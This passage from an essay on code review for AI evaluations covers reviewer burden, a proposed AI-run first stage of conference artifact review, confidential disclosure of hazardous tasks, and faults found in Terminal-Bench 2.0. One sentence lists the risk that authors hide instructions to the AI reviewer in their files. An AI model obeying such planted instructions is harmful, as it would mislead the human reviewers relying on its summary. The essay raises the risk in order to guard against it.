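Requiring code review would burden small teams most. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of resources, and leaves open which of its recommendations they should prioritize. Inspect Evals stopped doing full reviews of new evaluations because the reviews did not scale. A heavy requirement could leave evaluation to large companies, which can afford reviewers but also have the strongest interest in the results.

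A narrower requirement would avoid most of this. The scorer and the analysis script are often short enough to review in a day, and an automated audit can cover the tasks for a few hundred dollars. Teams can reduce the work further by using an established harness, since the reviewer then has to read only the code the team wrote. Authors who can do none of this could still state that nobody reviewed their code.

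Somebody also has to do the reviewing, and Chen notes that many conferences lack enough people to check code. Chen's solution is to give the first stage to an AI system that the conference controls:

1. Authors submit their code and data with a short list of claims, each linked to the script that should support it.
2. The system builds the software environment and runs the scripts, recording every failure and repair.
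3. It traces how the code calculates each figure and looks for faults such as results typed directly into the program.
4. It marks each claim as supported within stated limits, partly supported or unsupported, and writes a summary that the authors cannot edit.
5. Human reviewers read the summary and decide whether the work is important and new.

For expensive experiments, the system would run a smaller set of tests and repeat only a sample at full scale. Nobody has yet tested this design at a conference, and it would conflict with the NeurIPS track's ban on language models. Chen also lists its risks, including authors who hide instructions to the AI system in their files.

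Chen's doubts about AI agents rest partly on an early result from CORE-Bench, where the best agent reproduced 21% of the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 95% after manual checks, so running the code is no longer the main obstacle. It is harder to judge whether the code does what the paper claims.

Companies might object that code review would delay a release. STREAM describes teams that run and review evaluations under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. But it argues that this pressure increases the risk of errors, which is also a reason to check the code.

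Most of the delay can be avoided by reviewing the code early. A reviewer can read the scorer and the analysis script weeks ahead and test them on logs from an older model, then check only later changes to the code once the new model arrives. The International Network recommends a similar practice, preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. Some faults will appear only with the new model's replies, so someone still has to read a sample of those before the decision.

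### Hazardous and private tasks

Some prompts and tasks are hazardous, so requiring everyone to release everything would be dangerous. STREAM instead proposes that a company leave the hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

The same arrangement would work for code, although STREAM does not propose this. Several developers already share many evaluation details with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so the arrangement would build on existing practice.

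The reviewer's statement would have to be specific to be useful. "An independent expert reviewed our evaluation" could describe an hour's conversation. A better statement would identify the exact version of the code, list the files the reviewer read and the tests they ran, and report how many faults they found and whether the company fixed them. It should also name whoever paid for the review, because this information was most often missing from the reports Staufer and colleagues examined.

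Confidentiality agreements can prevent even this much disclosure. When evaluators can't share transcripts, CAISI suggests they publish the test configuration and explain how they reviewed the transcripts. A company that wants to keep its analysis script private needs a reason other than hazard.

### False assurance

A badge may lead readers to trust a faulty score. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who examined Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*. Before release, the benchmark's 89 tasks had gone through human review, language-model checks and deliberate attempts to cheat. Few benchmarks get as much scrutiny. Within months, it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks, and the researchers eventually found faults in 28 tasks (31%).

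They sorted the faults into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

| Fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 57% of the 28 |
| An outside package, website or service changed after release | 43% |
| The task has too little memory or time, or another fault in its environment | 29% |

In one task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, a requirement the instructions never mentioned. Most faults of the first kind were presumably present at release, so the reviewers had missed them. Nobody could have caught the second kind before release, because the outside software had not yet changed.

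The researchers repaired the tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. On the best-fit line, a score of 60% on the old version corresponds to about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above that line and rose three places. The overall order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, so the faults affected the scores more than they affected most comparisons between agents.

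Buchanan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need continuous checking. In their system, AI agents collect users' complaints and records of earlier runs, look for faults and propose repairs. The system also reruns each task's reference solution, which can reveal that an outside change has broken the task. A human maintainer makes the final decision on any repair. The system's precision was 57% and its recall 71%, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 listed as faulty. These figures may be too high, because the system had helped to create that list.

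The objection is sound for a permanent badge but weaker for a dated statement about one version. One useful idea from audit cards is that evaluators should say what would make their findings obsolete. A code review could lapse when someone changes the scorer, updates a package that affects scores or runs the benchmark on a new kind of agent. Many readers would not notice that a review had lapsed, but with no review they would have no date or version to check.

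### Whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere

Researchers could instead put the effort into study design. According to Heye and colleagues, artifact evaluation often misses design flaws. METR's experience gives some support to this alternative, since some of its estimates changed more when it expanded its task collection than when it corrected its script. A benchmark whose prompts have little to do with real misuse will not measure misuse well, even if its code is perfect.

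But writing and testing dozens of new tasks can take months, while reading an analysis script takes a day. Review also adds to the benefits of good design, since a broken scorer spoils the results of good tasks as easily as those of bad ones. Design deserves most of the budget, but a team that can build a benchmark can usually spare a day to review its scorer.

Independent replication has a stronger claim to priority than code review because it tests the paper's description as well as the code. But it requires access to the model and money for new runs, and outsiders can't replicate an evaluation whose tasks are secret.

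Independently rewriting only the scorer and the analysis script, then running them on the saved replies, takes less work than rewriting all the code and keeps much of the benefit. This is both a form of code review and a partial replication, and a sensible rule would let authors choose it instead of a line-by-line reading.

### One rule or several

A single rule for every evaluation would be simple, and nobody could avoid it by arguing that their work belongs in a less strict category. But it is hard to set one standard that suits both student projects and company model releases. Many student projects would never be published if they all needed an outside auditor, while a rule that required only a working link to the code could let companies release models based on results from scoring code that nobody else had read.

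Requirements already vary, by type of paper at NeurIPS and by risk in the EU Code. At NeurIPS, a benchmark suite needs code, but a theoretical analysis might not. The EU Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the safety chapter's obligations, according to *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), even those companies may use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

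None of these rules sets out a scale for reviewing evaluation code, but one could combine the five requirements in this way:

| Use of the score | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Early research result | A statement on who reviewed the code, and either the code itself or a reason for withholding it |
| Benchmark for other teams to use | The same, plus a rerun by someone else and tests of the scorer on known cases |
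| Decision to release, buy or regulate a model | The same, plus an independent reading of the scorer and the analysis script, in confidence if necessary |

Any such scale depends on its thresholds, which can go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and the Code's drafters warned that it might soon stop serving its purpose.

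The importance of a score can also change after publication. A student may publish a jailbreak benchmark as an early research result, and two years later a company may cite it as evidence that a new model is safe. Holding the student to the highest standard before publication would be unfair, and by the time the company cites the benchmark it is too late to do so. The company should therefore have to arrange the stricter review, because it relies on the score and can afford the review.
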